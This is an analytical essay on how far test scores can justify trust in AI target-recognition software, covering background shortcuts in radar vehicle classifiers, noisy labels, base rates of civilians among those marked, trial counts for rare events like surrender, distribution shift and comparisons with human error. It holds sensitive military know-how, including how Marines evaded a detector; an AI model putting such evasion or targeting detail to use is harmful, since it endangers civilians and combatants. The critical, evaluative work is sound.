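Nobody appears to have published measurements of shortcuts in software that classifies people in drone video. In target recognition, shortcuts have been measured best for radar images of vehicles. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes received along the path of an aircraft or satellite, and works at night and in any weather. A vehicle appears as a group of bright points with a dark shadow behind it. Engineers call the speckled ground around it clutter.

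Sandia National Laboratories collected the best-known set of such radar images in the 1990s. The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released it as MSTAR, short for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition. The usual test covers ten vehicle types, including the T-72 tank, the ZIL-131 lorry and a bulldozer, each centred in its image on flat grassland. Developers train on images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal and test on images taken at 15 degrees, so the two sets are very similar.

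Networks now score about 99 per cent on MSTAR, but more than half of studies in the field still use it, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Recent examples include *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), which tests a method for handling wrong labels, and *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026).

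Doubts about these scores are more than twenty years old. *ATR of battlefield targets by SAR* (Schumacher and Rosenbach, 2004) compared MSTAR with a British dataset and found that several methods did well by using clutter that was identical in the training and test images. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it identified more than 40 per cent of the vehicles, compared with 10 per cent by guessing.

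Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, estimated how much each part of the picture contributes to the score for the correct type. They divided each image into vehicle (t), shadow (s) and clutter (c), and replaced these parts with faint noise in every combination. The contribution of the clutter, its Shapley value, is a weighted average of what it adds:

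φ(c) = ⅓[v(c) − v(∅)] + ⅙[v(c,t) − v(t)] + ⅙[v(c,s) − v(s)] + ⅓[v(c,t,s) − v(t,s)]

Here v is the network's score when only the listed parts are visible, and v(∅) is its score when none are. Across eight networks, the clutter's share of the total ranged from 27 to 50 per cent. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2 per cent, also had the highest clutter share. The vehicle contributed only 27 per cent.

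A network can identify the type of vehicle from the grass because the vehicle's brightness relative to the ground varied by type, in much the same pattern in both sets of images. The height, density and moisture of the vegetation affect the echo. When Li and colleagues randomized the relative brightness, the clutter contributed less to the classifications, but the larger networks still used its texture.

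### Recognition with the vehicle removed

The preprint *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tests whether newer data and networks have overcome this problem. The newer data come from ATRNet-STAR, which Liu and colleagues built to replace MSTAR. It covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. Liu and colleagues placed the vehicles themselves and labelled them from deployment records and optical images. The labels should therefore be very reliable, and labelling errors are unlikely to explain a shortcut in these data.

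Shaya mainly used ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Shaya trained some networks on the whole image, some on the image with a blank square over the vehicle, and some on only the contents of that square. The square was the same size throughout each dataset, so it did not reveal the size of the vehicle. As a further check, Shaya trained other networks on only the position of the square. Shaya trained three networks for each kind of input and averaged their results.

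The table gives the percentage of vehicles that the networks identified correctly.

| What the network saw | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, random split | ATRNet-STAR, training scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Vehicle removed | 73.3 | 63.3 | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle and nearby ground only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 94.7 | 30.8 |
| Position of the square only | Vehicles always centred | 5.2 | 6.9 | 5.2 |
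| Guessing | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Shaya trained a separate network on MSTAR images in which a blank square left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and it still identified 73.3 per cent of the vehicles. This figure measures how much the surroundings reveal about the type of vehicle, not how much a network trained on unmasked images relies on them.

Networks scored almost as well with the vehicle alone as with the whole image. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) even reports that two older networks did better on MSTAR when trained on the vehicle alone. A network therefore doesn't need the background to score well, but a high score doesn't show whether it uses the background.

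The 63.3 per cent on ATRNet-STAR may partly reflect the random division of its images, with 70 per cent used for training and 30 per cent for testing. As Shaya notes, pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, and a random division puts them in both sets. The network may sometimes recognize the spot where a particular vehicle was parked.

The last two columns of the table show how networks trained on the sandstone and bare soil images performed when the scenes changed. They identified 96.8 per cent of vehicles in held-back images from the same scenes, but only 22.8 per cent in the city, factory and woodland. Hiding most of the background raised the second figure to 30.8 per cent, so the background caused some of the errors in the new scenes.

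The background explains only part of the fall, because accuracy also dropped from 94.7 to 30.8 per cent when most of the background was hidden. Buildings and trees can obscure a vehicle, or their echoes can mix with its own. The square was also 80 pixels wide, while a typical vehicle's rectangle measured 45 by 45, so even the "vehicle only" images contained a good deal of ground. The severe fall does not seem specific to Shaya's setup, since Liu and colleagues reported accuracies between 12.9 and 33.6 per cent for ten methods on the same change of scene.

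Shaya then repeated the tests with a foundation model, a network that developers train on a large general collection and then adapt to particular tasks. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had trained this model, SARATR-X, on about 180,000 unlabelled radar images. *SAMBA* (2026), which presents a newer radar model, describes SARATR-X as the first dedicated foundation model for this kind of target recognition. One might expect a model trained on radar images to rely more on the vehicle than one trained on everyday photographs.

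The surroundings were more useful to SARATR-X than to ConvNeXt. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2 per cent on MSTAR and 67.5 per cent on ATRNet-STAR, about 6 and 4 points more than ConvNeXt. The two networks scored almost the same on whole images, so the difference would not have shown in the usual score. SARATR-X identified 16.8 per cent of vehicles in new scenes, fewer than ConvNeXt did. Liu and colleagues found the opposite order, so neither network is clearly better in new scenes.

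Shaya suggests that SARATR-X learned a lot about terrain texture because it was originally trained to reconstruct hidden parts of radar images. Shaya did not test this explanation, and the comparison covers one foundation model and one way of adapting it.

### Vehicle types missing from the reference data

A military recognition system usually compares what it senses with a library of reference images, which may lack some vehicles at some angles. Shaya measured the effect of angle while keeping the number of training images constant. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Adding more training angles did not improve accuracy, though it might with more images at each angle.

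Shaya then trained the network on an incomplete library, which had images taken at both 15 and 60 degrees for 30 vehicle types but only at 15 degrees for the other ten. Shaya ran the experiment four times, so that each of the 40 types lacked 60-degree images once, and tested the network on images taken at 60 degrees.

When none of the 40 types had training images at 60 degrees, the network correctly identified 22.4 per cent of the pictures of ten of them. When the other 30 types had training images at 60 degrees, accuracy on those ten fell to 9.0 per cent, although the ten had as many training images as before. The network assigned 89.5 per cent of their pictures to one of the other 30 types, compared with the 75 per cent expected from random guessing among all 40.

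According to Shaya, the general look of pictures taken at 60 degrees became a clue to the type. During training, every such picture belonged to one of the 30 types in the library, so the network treated anything that looked similar as one of them. As in the armed shepherd problem, every picture with the feature had a label from the same group, and the training data contained no counterexamples.

The network correctly identified 68.6 per cent of the library types at 60 degrees. A user who tested only those types would think it reasonably competent at that angle and would not notice the gap. But the effect depends on the size of the gap. When the network was trained at 30 degrees and tested at 45, its accuracy on the missing types was only 2.4 points lower.

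Shaya calls the errors confident misidentifications, but the results show only which type the network chose, not how confident it was. The network also had to choose one of the 40 types. A system that could abstain might have rejected some of these pictures.

### From vehicles to people

Shaya is the preprint's only author, and no one else appears to have replicated the results yet, though the public code makes replication easier. Earlier research supports the MSTAR result well, but the findings on the foundation model and the incomplete library are new and based on fewer experiments.

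None of these tests used legal categories. MSTAR labels a ZIL-131 as a ZIL-131, whether an army or a farmer is driving it.

The argument about two rules applies to people as much as to vehicles, because the loss is the same whatever the pictures show. Battlefield recordings probably allow similar shortcuts. If most soldiers in a dataset are in trenches and most civilians are in streets, a classifier can do well by recognizing trenches. Testing on new recordings from the same front line would not expose this if most soldiers there are also in trenches and most civilians in streets.

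Any estimate of how strongly such a classifier would rely on trenches is a guess. Shaya's percentages do not apply here, because radar images of parked vehicles have little in common with video of moving people. Video may show more of the person, which could make the background less important. But people in drone footage are often only a few pixels wide, and they change clothes and posture, so the background could also matter more.

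Surroundings are sometimes relevant. A man in a front-line trench is more likely to be a soldier than a man at a market stall is, and a human observer would consider that. But the observer can also consider that villagers may be sheltering in an abandoned trench. A classifier that has never trained on such a case has no basis for treating it differently from a trench held by soldiers.

### Correct answers for the wrong reason

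A classifier that detects rifles will often identify fighters correctly. Whether such an identification can justify an attack depends partly on what counts as knowledge. Devitt discusses several philosophical accounts of knowledge as standards for autonomous weapons, without arguing for or against the weapons.

On the traditional account, knowledge is justified true belief. Devitt describes a soldier who concludes that a man is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is helping him. The man is a civilian, but the organization also helps fighters, so the soldier was right only by luck. Devitt argues that targeting should not depend on luck. On this view, a weapon that attacks a fighter because he is armed attacks the right person without adequate grounds.

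The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a more exact test in 1981. A true belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false and would hold it if it were true. In a district where shepherds carry rifles, the classifier fails the first condition, because it marks the armed fighter correctly but would have marked him the same way if he had been a shepherd.

The duty to verify targets supports this objection, because it concerns what attackers do before they attack. An attacker who checked only for a rifle may have verified too little, even if the person they killed turns out to have been a fighter.

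Under reliabilism, the opposing view, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if nobody can explain how the process works. People trust a thermometer because its readings are dependable, even though it cannot give reasons for them. Devitt considers this approach useful for software whose workings people cannot follow, because testers can still measure how reliable it is. Soldiers also act on skills they cannot put into words, such as a fighter pilot's sense of how to evade detection. Supporters could add that how often a weapon makes mistakes matters more to civilians at risk than how it reaches its results.

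This reply works as long as the weapon remains reliable where it is used. Shaya's network was right 96.8 per cent of the time in familiar scenes and 22.8 per cent in new ones, so its reliability depended on the scene, unlike that of a good thermometer. If a weapon must be reliable everywhere an army may send it, including districts with armed shepherds, many shortcuts also fail the reliabilist's test.

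The disagreement is harder to resolve when a shortcut works. If only fighters carry rifles in a particular valley, a reliabilist could accept software that identifies fighters by detecting rifles. The software might also pass Nozick's test, because a man there who was not a fighter would not be carrying a rifle.

According to Devitt, an autonomous drone could navigate on the basis of probabilities, but to use lethal force it would need appropriate human control and "reflective knowledge", which includes an understanding of how a belief came about. This understanding is useful because rifles may stop being a reliable sign of who is a fighter. Fighters may start hiding their weapons, or armed herders may arrive for the summer. A commander who knows that the software relies on rifles to identify fighters can withdraw it when the herders arrive. Its past success rate alone would give the commander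 no reason to do so.

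## What a test score can and cannot show

If nobody can follow how a classifier reaches its answers, trust in it has to be based on its test results. A developer might report that its answers matched the labels on 98 per cent of the test recordings. That figure could be correct and still be a poor guide to how often the weapon would attack civilians.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Suppose software classifies the person in each of 10,000 test recordings as a fighter or a civilian, and its answer differs from the label in 200 of the recordings, or 2 per cent. Suppose also that the annotators got 500 labels wrong, or 5 per cent, because they could not see the facts that decide a person's status.

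With only two classes, the classifier is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong label. If all 200 disagreements fall on wrong labels, the classifier avoids 200 of the annotators' mistakes and repeats the other 300, so its true error rate is 3 per cent. If all 200 fall on correct labels, it makes 200 mistakes of its own and repeats all 500 of the annotators', and its true error rate is 7 per cent. In general, if the classifier disagrees with the labels at rate d and the labels are wrong at rate h, the true error rate e lies within these limits:

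|d − h| ≤ e ≤ d + h

*Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) shows that a tester can make up for imperfect labels with more examples, and may need surprisingly few, if the classifier's mistakes are independent of the annotators' and the mislabelling rate is known. The paper also derives upper and lower bounds for the harder case, where the classifier's mistakes and the annotators' are related.

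The classifier's mistakes in this example cannot be independent of the annotators' mistakes. If they were, even a flawless classifier would disagree with about 5 per cent of the labels, and a flawed one would disagree with more. A disagreement rate of only 2 per cent therefore shows that the classifier repeats annotators' mistakes. A classifier that repeated all 500 would score 100 per cent despite being wrong about 5 per cent of the people. A developer who chose by score would prefer it to one that classified every person correctly, which would score 95 per cent.

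Wrong labels are common even in widely used test sets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten of them. They used software to flag doubtful labels, then had five online workers review each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest sets. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. They estimated that on average at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15 per cent for a set of handwritten digits to about 10 per cent for a set of sketches. In ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong. The true numbers may be higher, because the workers saw only examples that the software had flagged.

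On the mislabelled ImageNet pictures, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and scored worse than them once the researchers had corrected the labels. The overall ranking of the networks did not change. But the small network ResNet-18 would have ranked above the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled pictures had risen by just 6 per cent.

The workers could correct these labels because they could usually see the right answer in the picture, but a person's role in an armed group is seldom visible in one.

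Most research on wrong labels concerns how to train a classifier despite them. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (2026) points out that much less of it examines whether the reported scores are still valid. According to *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026), scores measured against wrong labels can substantially overstate a model's accuracy on correctly labelled data.

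Wrong labels can also make a classifier look worse than it is. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, found that labels from email users and outside reviewers were wrong more often than the best spam filters, including filters trained on labels from the same source. This can happen because random mistakes partly cancel out in training, but consistent mistakes, such as labelling every armed shepherd a fighter, do not.

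*On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* (Su, 2024) offers a partial remedy, a method that estimates a classifier's true accuracy from imperfect labels and gives a margin of uncertainty. Su also shows that several mediocre annotators can together be as informative as one expert. Su works at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and the US defence department funded the research.

To use the method, a tester needs a model of how annotators err, which could come from a smaller set of examples with verified answers. Someone can verify a label that names a tank's model by checking the actual tank. Su notes that no method of this kind will work if the labels provide no information about the correct answer. Labels for fighters and civilians who look identical on the recording come close to that case.

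### How many of the people marked are civilians

Even with perfect labels, a test score alone cannot show what share of the people a weapon marks as targets are civilians, because that share also depends on how many fighters are present.

Suppose the software detects 95 per cent of fighters and wrongly marks 2 per cent of civilians. Among 1,000 people, 50 of whom are fighters, it marks on average 47.5 fighters and 19 of the 950 civilians. About 29 per cent of the people it marks are then civilians. If only 5 of the 1,000 people are fighters, the share is about 81 per cent. The general formula is

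civilian share = f(1 − π) / ( f(1 − π) + sπ )

where π is the share of fighters in the population, s is the share of fighters that the software detects and f is the share of civilians that it wrongly marks.

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Civilians among those marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 2% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 19 | 29% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 19.9 | 81% |

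The top row, with 500 fighters, could describe a test set that developers balanced to include enough examples of each class. They could truthfully report that only 2 per cent of the people marked in their test were civilians. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem either. In the population with 5 fighters, the software classifies 98 per cent of people correctly, but software that never marked anyone would classify 99.5 per cent correctly.

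A commander would not normally send a weapon to search a random crowd. In a trench system where 900 of 1,000 people are soldiers, the same software would mark 855 soldiers and 2 civilians. But somebody has to estimate the share of fighters beforehand, using the same informants, intercepts and observation that establish who is a fighter, and the estimate can go out of date when residents return. To keep civilians to 5 per cent of those marked where only 5 people in 1,000 are fighters, the software could wrongly mark no more than about one civilian in 4,000, an error rate 80 times lower than 2 per cent.

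A test usually counts each recording once, whereas a drone circling over a village may classify the same civilian many times. If it made ten independent judgements, each with a 2 per cent chance of error, it would have an 18 per cent chance of misclassifying the civilian at least once. Judgements about the same person are likely to be similar, so the real figure is probably lower, but a test on single pictures can't show by how much.

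The number of errors also depends on how fast a system works. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues that even software with a low error rate would endanger thousands of civilians, because it proposes targets much faster than people do. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports a claim by Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then headed the US agency in charge of Project Maven, that the system could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. Maven's error rates are not public. If each decision concerned a different person in a population with 5 fighters per 1,000, a system with a 2 per cent error rate would wrongly mark about 20 civilians an hour.

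### Rare cases and the number of trials

Some of the most serious mistakes involve events that testers rarely see, such as surrenders. Even if a classifier correctly recognizes a surrender in all of n independent trials, its failure rate could still be above zero, because a run of successes may be luck.

If the failure rate is p, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of being misled by luck, so they look for the value of p that would produce such a run 5 per cent of the time:

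(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a weapon completes n trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. To show with that confidence that it misreads no more than 0.1 per cent of surrenders, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021), a study of self-driving cars, gives the multiplier as 2.99 for 95 per cent confidence and 9.21 for 99.99 per cent, the strictest level it considers. Meeting that level would require about 9,200 trials without a failure.

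A good system can easily fail this test. If the software's true failure rate were 0.05 per cent, half the permitted maximum, it would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a mistake. After one mistake, the tester would need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore calculates the number of trials from both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one.

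The trials must also be independent. At 30 frames a second, 100 seconds of video contain 3,000 frames, but if those frames show only ten surrenders, they provide little more evidence than ten trials. Ten successes in ten trials would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 26 per cent.

The tester also cannot use just any available recordings. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* notes that existing test cases often have a different distribution from the situations a system meets in operation. If a tester divides 3,000 trials equally among ten conditions, such as snow, darkness and dense woodland, each condition has only 300 trials, which can support an error limit of 1 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. A weapon could therefore meet the 0.1 per cent limit overall and still misread surrenders much more often at night.

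Wrong labels can also hide failures from a test. Testers would build a test set for surrender from recordings that annotators had labelled as surrenders. If a man tried to surrender but could not raise his injured arm, and an annotator labelled him as a fighter, the set would not include his recording. The software could then recognize all 3,000 examples of people raising both hands, and the result would provide no evidence about whether it recognizes surrender by people who cannot.

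Developers of self-driving cars face the same problem. According to *Certified Control* (2021), cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers, who cause about one per 100 million miles. Changing the code invalidates the evidence. Drone software needs frequent updates as the enemy changes its camouflage, so a tester might have to start again before finishing the first 3,000 trials. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) quotes an official US study that found conventional testing "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts".

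Other evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines test results with what engineers already have good reason to believe about a vehicle. If no fatal accident occurs, this approach can provide high confidence after substantially fewer miles. A long record of correct identifications might similarly reduce the testing needed for a radar-homing weapon, but there seems to be no comparable record for identifying surrender.

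### When conditions change

All these calculations assume that the weapon will meet the same kinds of cases in use as in the test. A difference between the two is called a distribution shift. In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) argues that autonomous weapons cannot avoid such shifts, because battlefields are harsh, change quickly and contain enemies who try to mislead the weapons. The weapons may therefore perform differently in use than in testing, and some failures on unfamiliar data will be "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate".

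In the announcement of the UNIDIR (2021) report, Holland Michel calls autonomous systems unique because their failures are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". This is somewhat too strong. Soldiers also fail in ways that nobody predicted, and engineers can foresee many changes in conditions, such as snow or a new camera, and test for them. The claim is more convincing for combinations of conditions that nobody thought to test.

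Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes some cases from the UNIDIR report and similar research. In October 2020, an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated software that was supposed to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the same video demonstration, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. The article also describes a hypothetical infrared sensor that mistakes the heat of several radiators for people. If that error had never appeared in testing, soldiers would have no reason to suspect it until after the shooting.

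Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, distinguish two ways a model can become outdated. The surroundings may change as a war continues, so new images no longer resemble the training images. The correct answer for a given image may also change, for example when an army adopts new uniforms or a government changes a legal definition.

A developer may notice a change in surroundings by comparing recent images with old ones. A change in a legal definition is harder to detect from the data, because the images stay the same and only the correct labels change. If a government decides that a group's drivers no longer count as members, software trained under the old rule will continue to mark them as members, and a test that uses the old labels will score this as correct.

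Even a moderate shift can have a large effect when fighters are rare. If the share of civilians wrongly marked as fighters rises from 2 to 10 per cent, the software marks 95 civilians instead of 19 in the population with 50 fighters. Civilians then make up 67 per cent of the people it marks.

Airwars reported in March 2026 that the accuracy of Maven, which is in military use, can fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain such as western Iraq, and that snow, dense foliage and decoys also cause problems. The report does not explain how accuracy was measured, so the figure is a weak basis for calculation. A fall of that size is plausible, though, because the radar networks in Shaya's experiment also lost most of their accuracy in new scenes.

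The same investigation suggests that the US military may be unable to measure such failures. In February 2024 a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A Central Command official had said that Maven helped identify targets for the more than 85 strikes that night. A spokesperson first told Airwars and The Independent that nothing indicated the use of AI, and later that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the official had described. Without a record of which strikes used the software, nobody can calculate its error rate in the field or notice if it rises.

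Enemies can also cause a shift deliberately. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) recounts a DARPA test of software that had learned to recognize Marines. Eight Marines tried to fool the software. Some turned somersaults, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree, and the software failed to detect them. It might still have scored very well on an ordinary test, because Marines do not usually move or hide in these ways.

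Deception also undermines the 3/n rule, which depends on the trials being a random sample of what the weapon will meet. An enemy who finds a disguise that works will keep using it. In the DARPA test the mistake would have spared soldiers, but if fighters dress as farmers and developers retrain the software to find them, more real farmers may match the target profile.

### Whether machines need only do better than people

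Supporters of autonomous weapons can accept these limits and reply that people also make mistakes, get tired and encounter situations they never trained for. On this view, a machine needs to make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces, and a government that refused to use a better machine would cause avoidable civilian deaths. This argument is serious, but it requires a measurement of how often people are wrong.

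The most extensive work on this comes from CNA, a research organization that advises the US military. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on CNA's analysis of about 2,000 incidents. In Afghanistan, US forces had mistaken civilians for the target in about half of the incidents. The forces had assumed instead that they were hitting valid targets and harming civilians nearby. Lewis and Ilachinski say this assumption is why measures taken between 2006 and 2008 to reduce civilian harm did not work.

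Misidentification can be divided into two forms. In a misperception, soldiers mistake a civilian for a threat because of the civilian's appearance or behaviour. In a misassociation, they attach correct information about a fighter to the wrong person, for instance when a surveillance crew following a fighter's car starts following a civilian's car without noticing. Software could plausibly help with misassociation by warning the crew that the car has changed. Testers could measure how well it does this, because they can arrange for two cars to cross paths and know which is which.

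Human error also depends on how people work. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two figures digging in a road and thought they might be laying a bomb. The crew had time to move to another angle, and saw that the figures were children. After forces in Afghanistan changed their procedures in 2009, civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year. A machine might therefore do better than a hurried crew and worse than a patient one. According to Crootof, the Pentagon later hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm and has since eliminated the positions. If human performance declines as a result, a machine could outperform people even if it has not improved.

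The finding that half of the incidents involved misidentification covers only strikes that harmed civilians, so it is not an error rate. Suppose crews carry out 1,000 strikes, 20 of which harm civilians, and in 10 of these the crew has mistaken a single civilian for a fighter. Misidentification then occurs in 1 per cent of strikes. The classifier's 2 per cent is a share of all the civilians it examined, so a fair comparison requires the number of civilians the crews examined, including those they decided not to attack, whom armies rarely record. If the crews examined 10,000 civilians, they misidentified 0.1 per cent, far fewer than the classifier, but if they examined 500, they misidentified 2 per cent, the same as the classifier.

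Purely human mistakes are also hard to isolate. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crootof writes that the ship's combat system had displayed the airliner with the symbol for a fighter jet, and that the crew trusted the display despite contrary data. An analyst could count this as human error, machine error or both.

Recognition errors are only one source of civilian harm. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* identifies 12 pathways by which military operations harm civilians. Better recognition before launch would not help a person who walks into the target area afterwards.

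### The disputed record of human error

Any figure for human error depends on investigations into whom a strike killed. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) shows how uncertain their findings are. The New York Times obtained 1,311 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning that the strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties.

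A researcher who accepted only those cases would count 216 incidents, and one who believed every report would count 1,311, about six times as many. Neither number is likely to be correct. Some reports may be mistaken or concern another country's aircraft, but reviewers interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. They often rejected a report because the video showed no bodies, even if the video was too short to show whether anyone had died. Other deaths may never have been reported.

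Reporters visited the sites of 60 incidents that the military considered credible and about three dozen others, and found hundreds of uncounted deaths. In July 2016 US forces bombed three sites near Tokhar in Syria and reported killing 85 fighters. According to Khan, the bombs hit houses where villagers were sheltering and killed more than 120 of them. Anyone who used the original report as ground truth would have recorded 85 correct identifications.

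Some errors in the record did not involve difficult legal questions. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reviewers dropped a claim of about 30 deaths in the Mosul neighbourhood of Siha because they could not find the place. The Times found it on Google Maps, spelled "Sihah". The Department of Defense's earlier study, *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties*, found that no person or organization in the department was responsible for assessing the problem comprehensively.

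The causes are also disputed. In more than half of the cases the military accepted, one or two civilians entered the target area after the weapon had been fired, whereas Lewis and Ilachinski found misidentification in about half of the Afghan incidents. Differences between the wars may explain some of this gap. The military may also accept a case more readily when its own video shows a civilian arriving than when it would have to admit that the supposed fighters were civilians. Lewis told PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes* that he had seen the same patterns repeatedly in thousands of strikes. Two senior US commanders denied that systemic problems were causing the casualties.

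Deaths missing from military records make people look more accurate than they are, as supporters of autonomous weapons could fairly point out. If developers take their test labels from the same records, the missing deaths make the software look more accurate too. A fair comparison would give people and software the same cases and grade both against independently established facts. Testers can do this for vehicle types, but to establish whether a person belongs to an armed group they would need something like the Times's visits, which are slow and dangerous and mostly cover places already bombed.

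A lower error rate would also not guarantee fewer deaths, because a machine might be used in more attacks. People who misidentify the target in 1 per cent of 1,000 attacks make 10 mistakes, while a machine that does so in 0.5 per cent of 10,000 attacks makes 50. Such an increase is plausible, since Whitworth has said that a targeting team of 20 people using Maven outperformed the 2,000-person cell for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Soldiers also differ, so one may hesitate where another would fire, but a thousand drones with the same software would tend to repeat the same mistake whenever the same situation arose, until somebody noticed and withdrew them.

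## Technical checks and what each can establish

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) concludes that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because a small change in the input can change a model's output and because developers keep changing the systems. Testers therefore need evidence beyond an accuracy score. Some checks come from military testing offices. Others come from research on medicine, education or criminal justice, and nobody appears to have published a trial of those checks on a weapon.

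### Better labels

The simplest improvement is to have several people label each recording. Suppose each of three annotators mislabels 10 per cent of the recordings, and their mistakes are independent. The majority label is then wrong for 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent, of the recordings. If all three mislabel the same recordings because the same pixels mislead them, the majority label is still wrong for 10 per cent.

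*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses a person's height to explain the difference between random and systematic error. The average of many ruler measurements approaches the true height if the ruler has no bias. But people overstate their height on dating websites, men more than women, and averaging more of these reports would not remove the exaggeration.

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more refined method than a majority vote. It estimates how often each annotator confuses each class, without knowing the correct answers. For a recording with labels ℓ₁ to ℓ_K from K annotators, the probability that the true class is c is proportional to

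π(c) × e₁(c, ℓ₁) × e₂(c, ℓ₂) × … × e_K(c, ℓ_K)

Here π(c) is the share of recordings in class c, and eₖ(c, ℓ) is the probability that annotator k gives label ℓ when the true class is c. The software starts with a guess at each recording's class, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each annotator's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. If one annotator calls most tools rifles, that annotator's "rifle" labels count for less.

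Multiplying the probabilities assumes that annotators make mistakes independently once the true class is fixed. If they all label armed shepherds "fighter", their estimated accuracy will be very high. The method can reduce errors from individual carelessness, but it cannot supply a fact that none of the annotators could observe.

A "cannot tell" label records that the fact is missing, which changes how a test result should be interpreted. Suppose annotators give this label to 3,000 of 10,000 people, and the software disagrees with 140 of the other 7,000 labels, or 2 per cent. Even if those 7,000 labels are all correct, the software could be wrong about 140 to 3,140 people, or 1.4 to 31.4 per cent of the total. A developer who excluded the 3,000 people labelled "cannot tell" would report only the 2 per cent.

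None of these labelling methods is specific to weapons. Checking labels works well when reviewers can settle the answer by reading a document. For example, *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests language models on military rules, and its reviewers confirmed that the source text supported each correct answer and that the other options were wrong. An annotator looking at a man with a sack usually has no such document.

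### Testing a proxy against the intended property

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the property it is meant to measure. Social scientists test it in several ways because they often study things they can't observe directly, such as social status. Jacobs and Wallach adapt these tests to software, mainly to find unfairness in fields like education and health care. The table applies some of these tests to carrying a rifle as a proxy for belonging to an armed group.

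| Type of validity | Question | Applied to the rifle |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, since many fighters carry rifles |
| Content | Does the proxy cover the whole property and nothing else? | No, it omits unarmed commanders and includes hunters |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the property? | Compare it with membership established from captured documents |
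| Discriminant | Does it measure something else instead? | Check whether it mainly identifies herders or people guarding their homes |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that were not part of it? | Check whether the people it marks later appear in the group's records |

These checks can find serious faults. Jacobs and Wallach describe health care software that selected patients for extra help. Only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black. The software used the cost of care as a proxy for need, but Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs. A test of how well the software predicted costs would not have revealed this fault.

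Agreement between measures can also mislead. Two programs that both use arrests as a proxy for crime will tend to agree, even if arrests are a poor proxy. Similarly, if software marks people as members of an armed group because of their phone contacts, and analysts confirm its choices using the same contacts, their agreement is weak evidence that those people are members.

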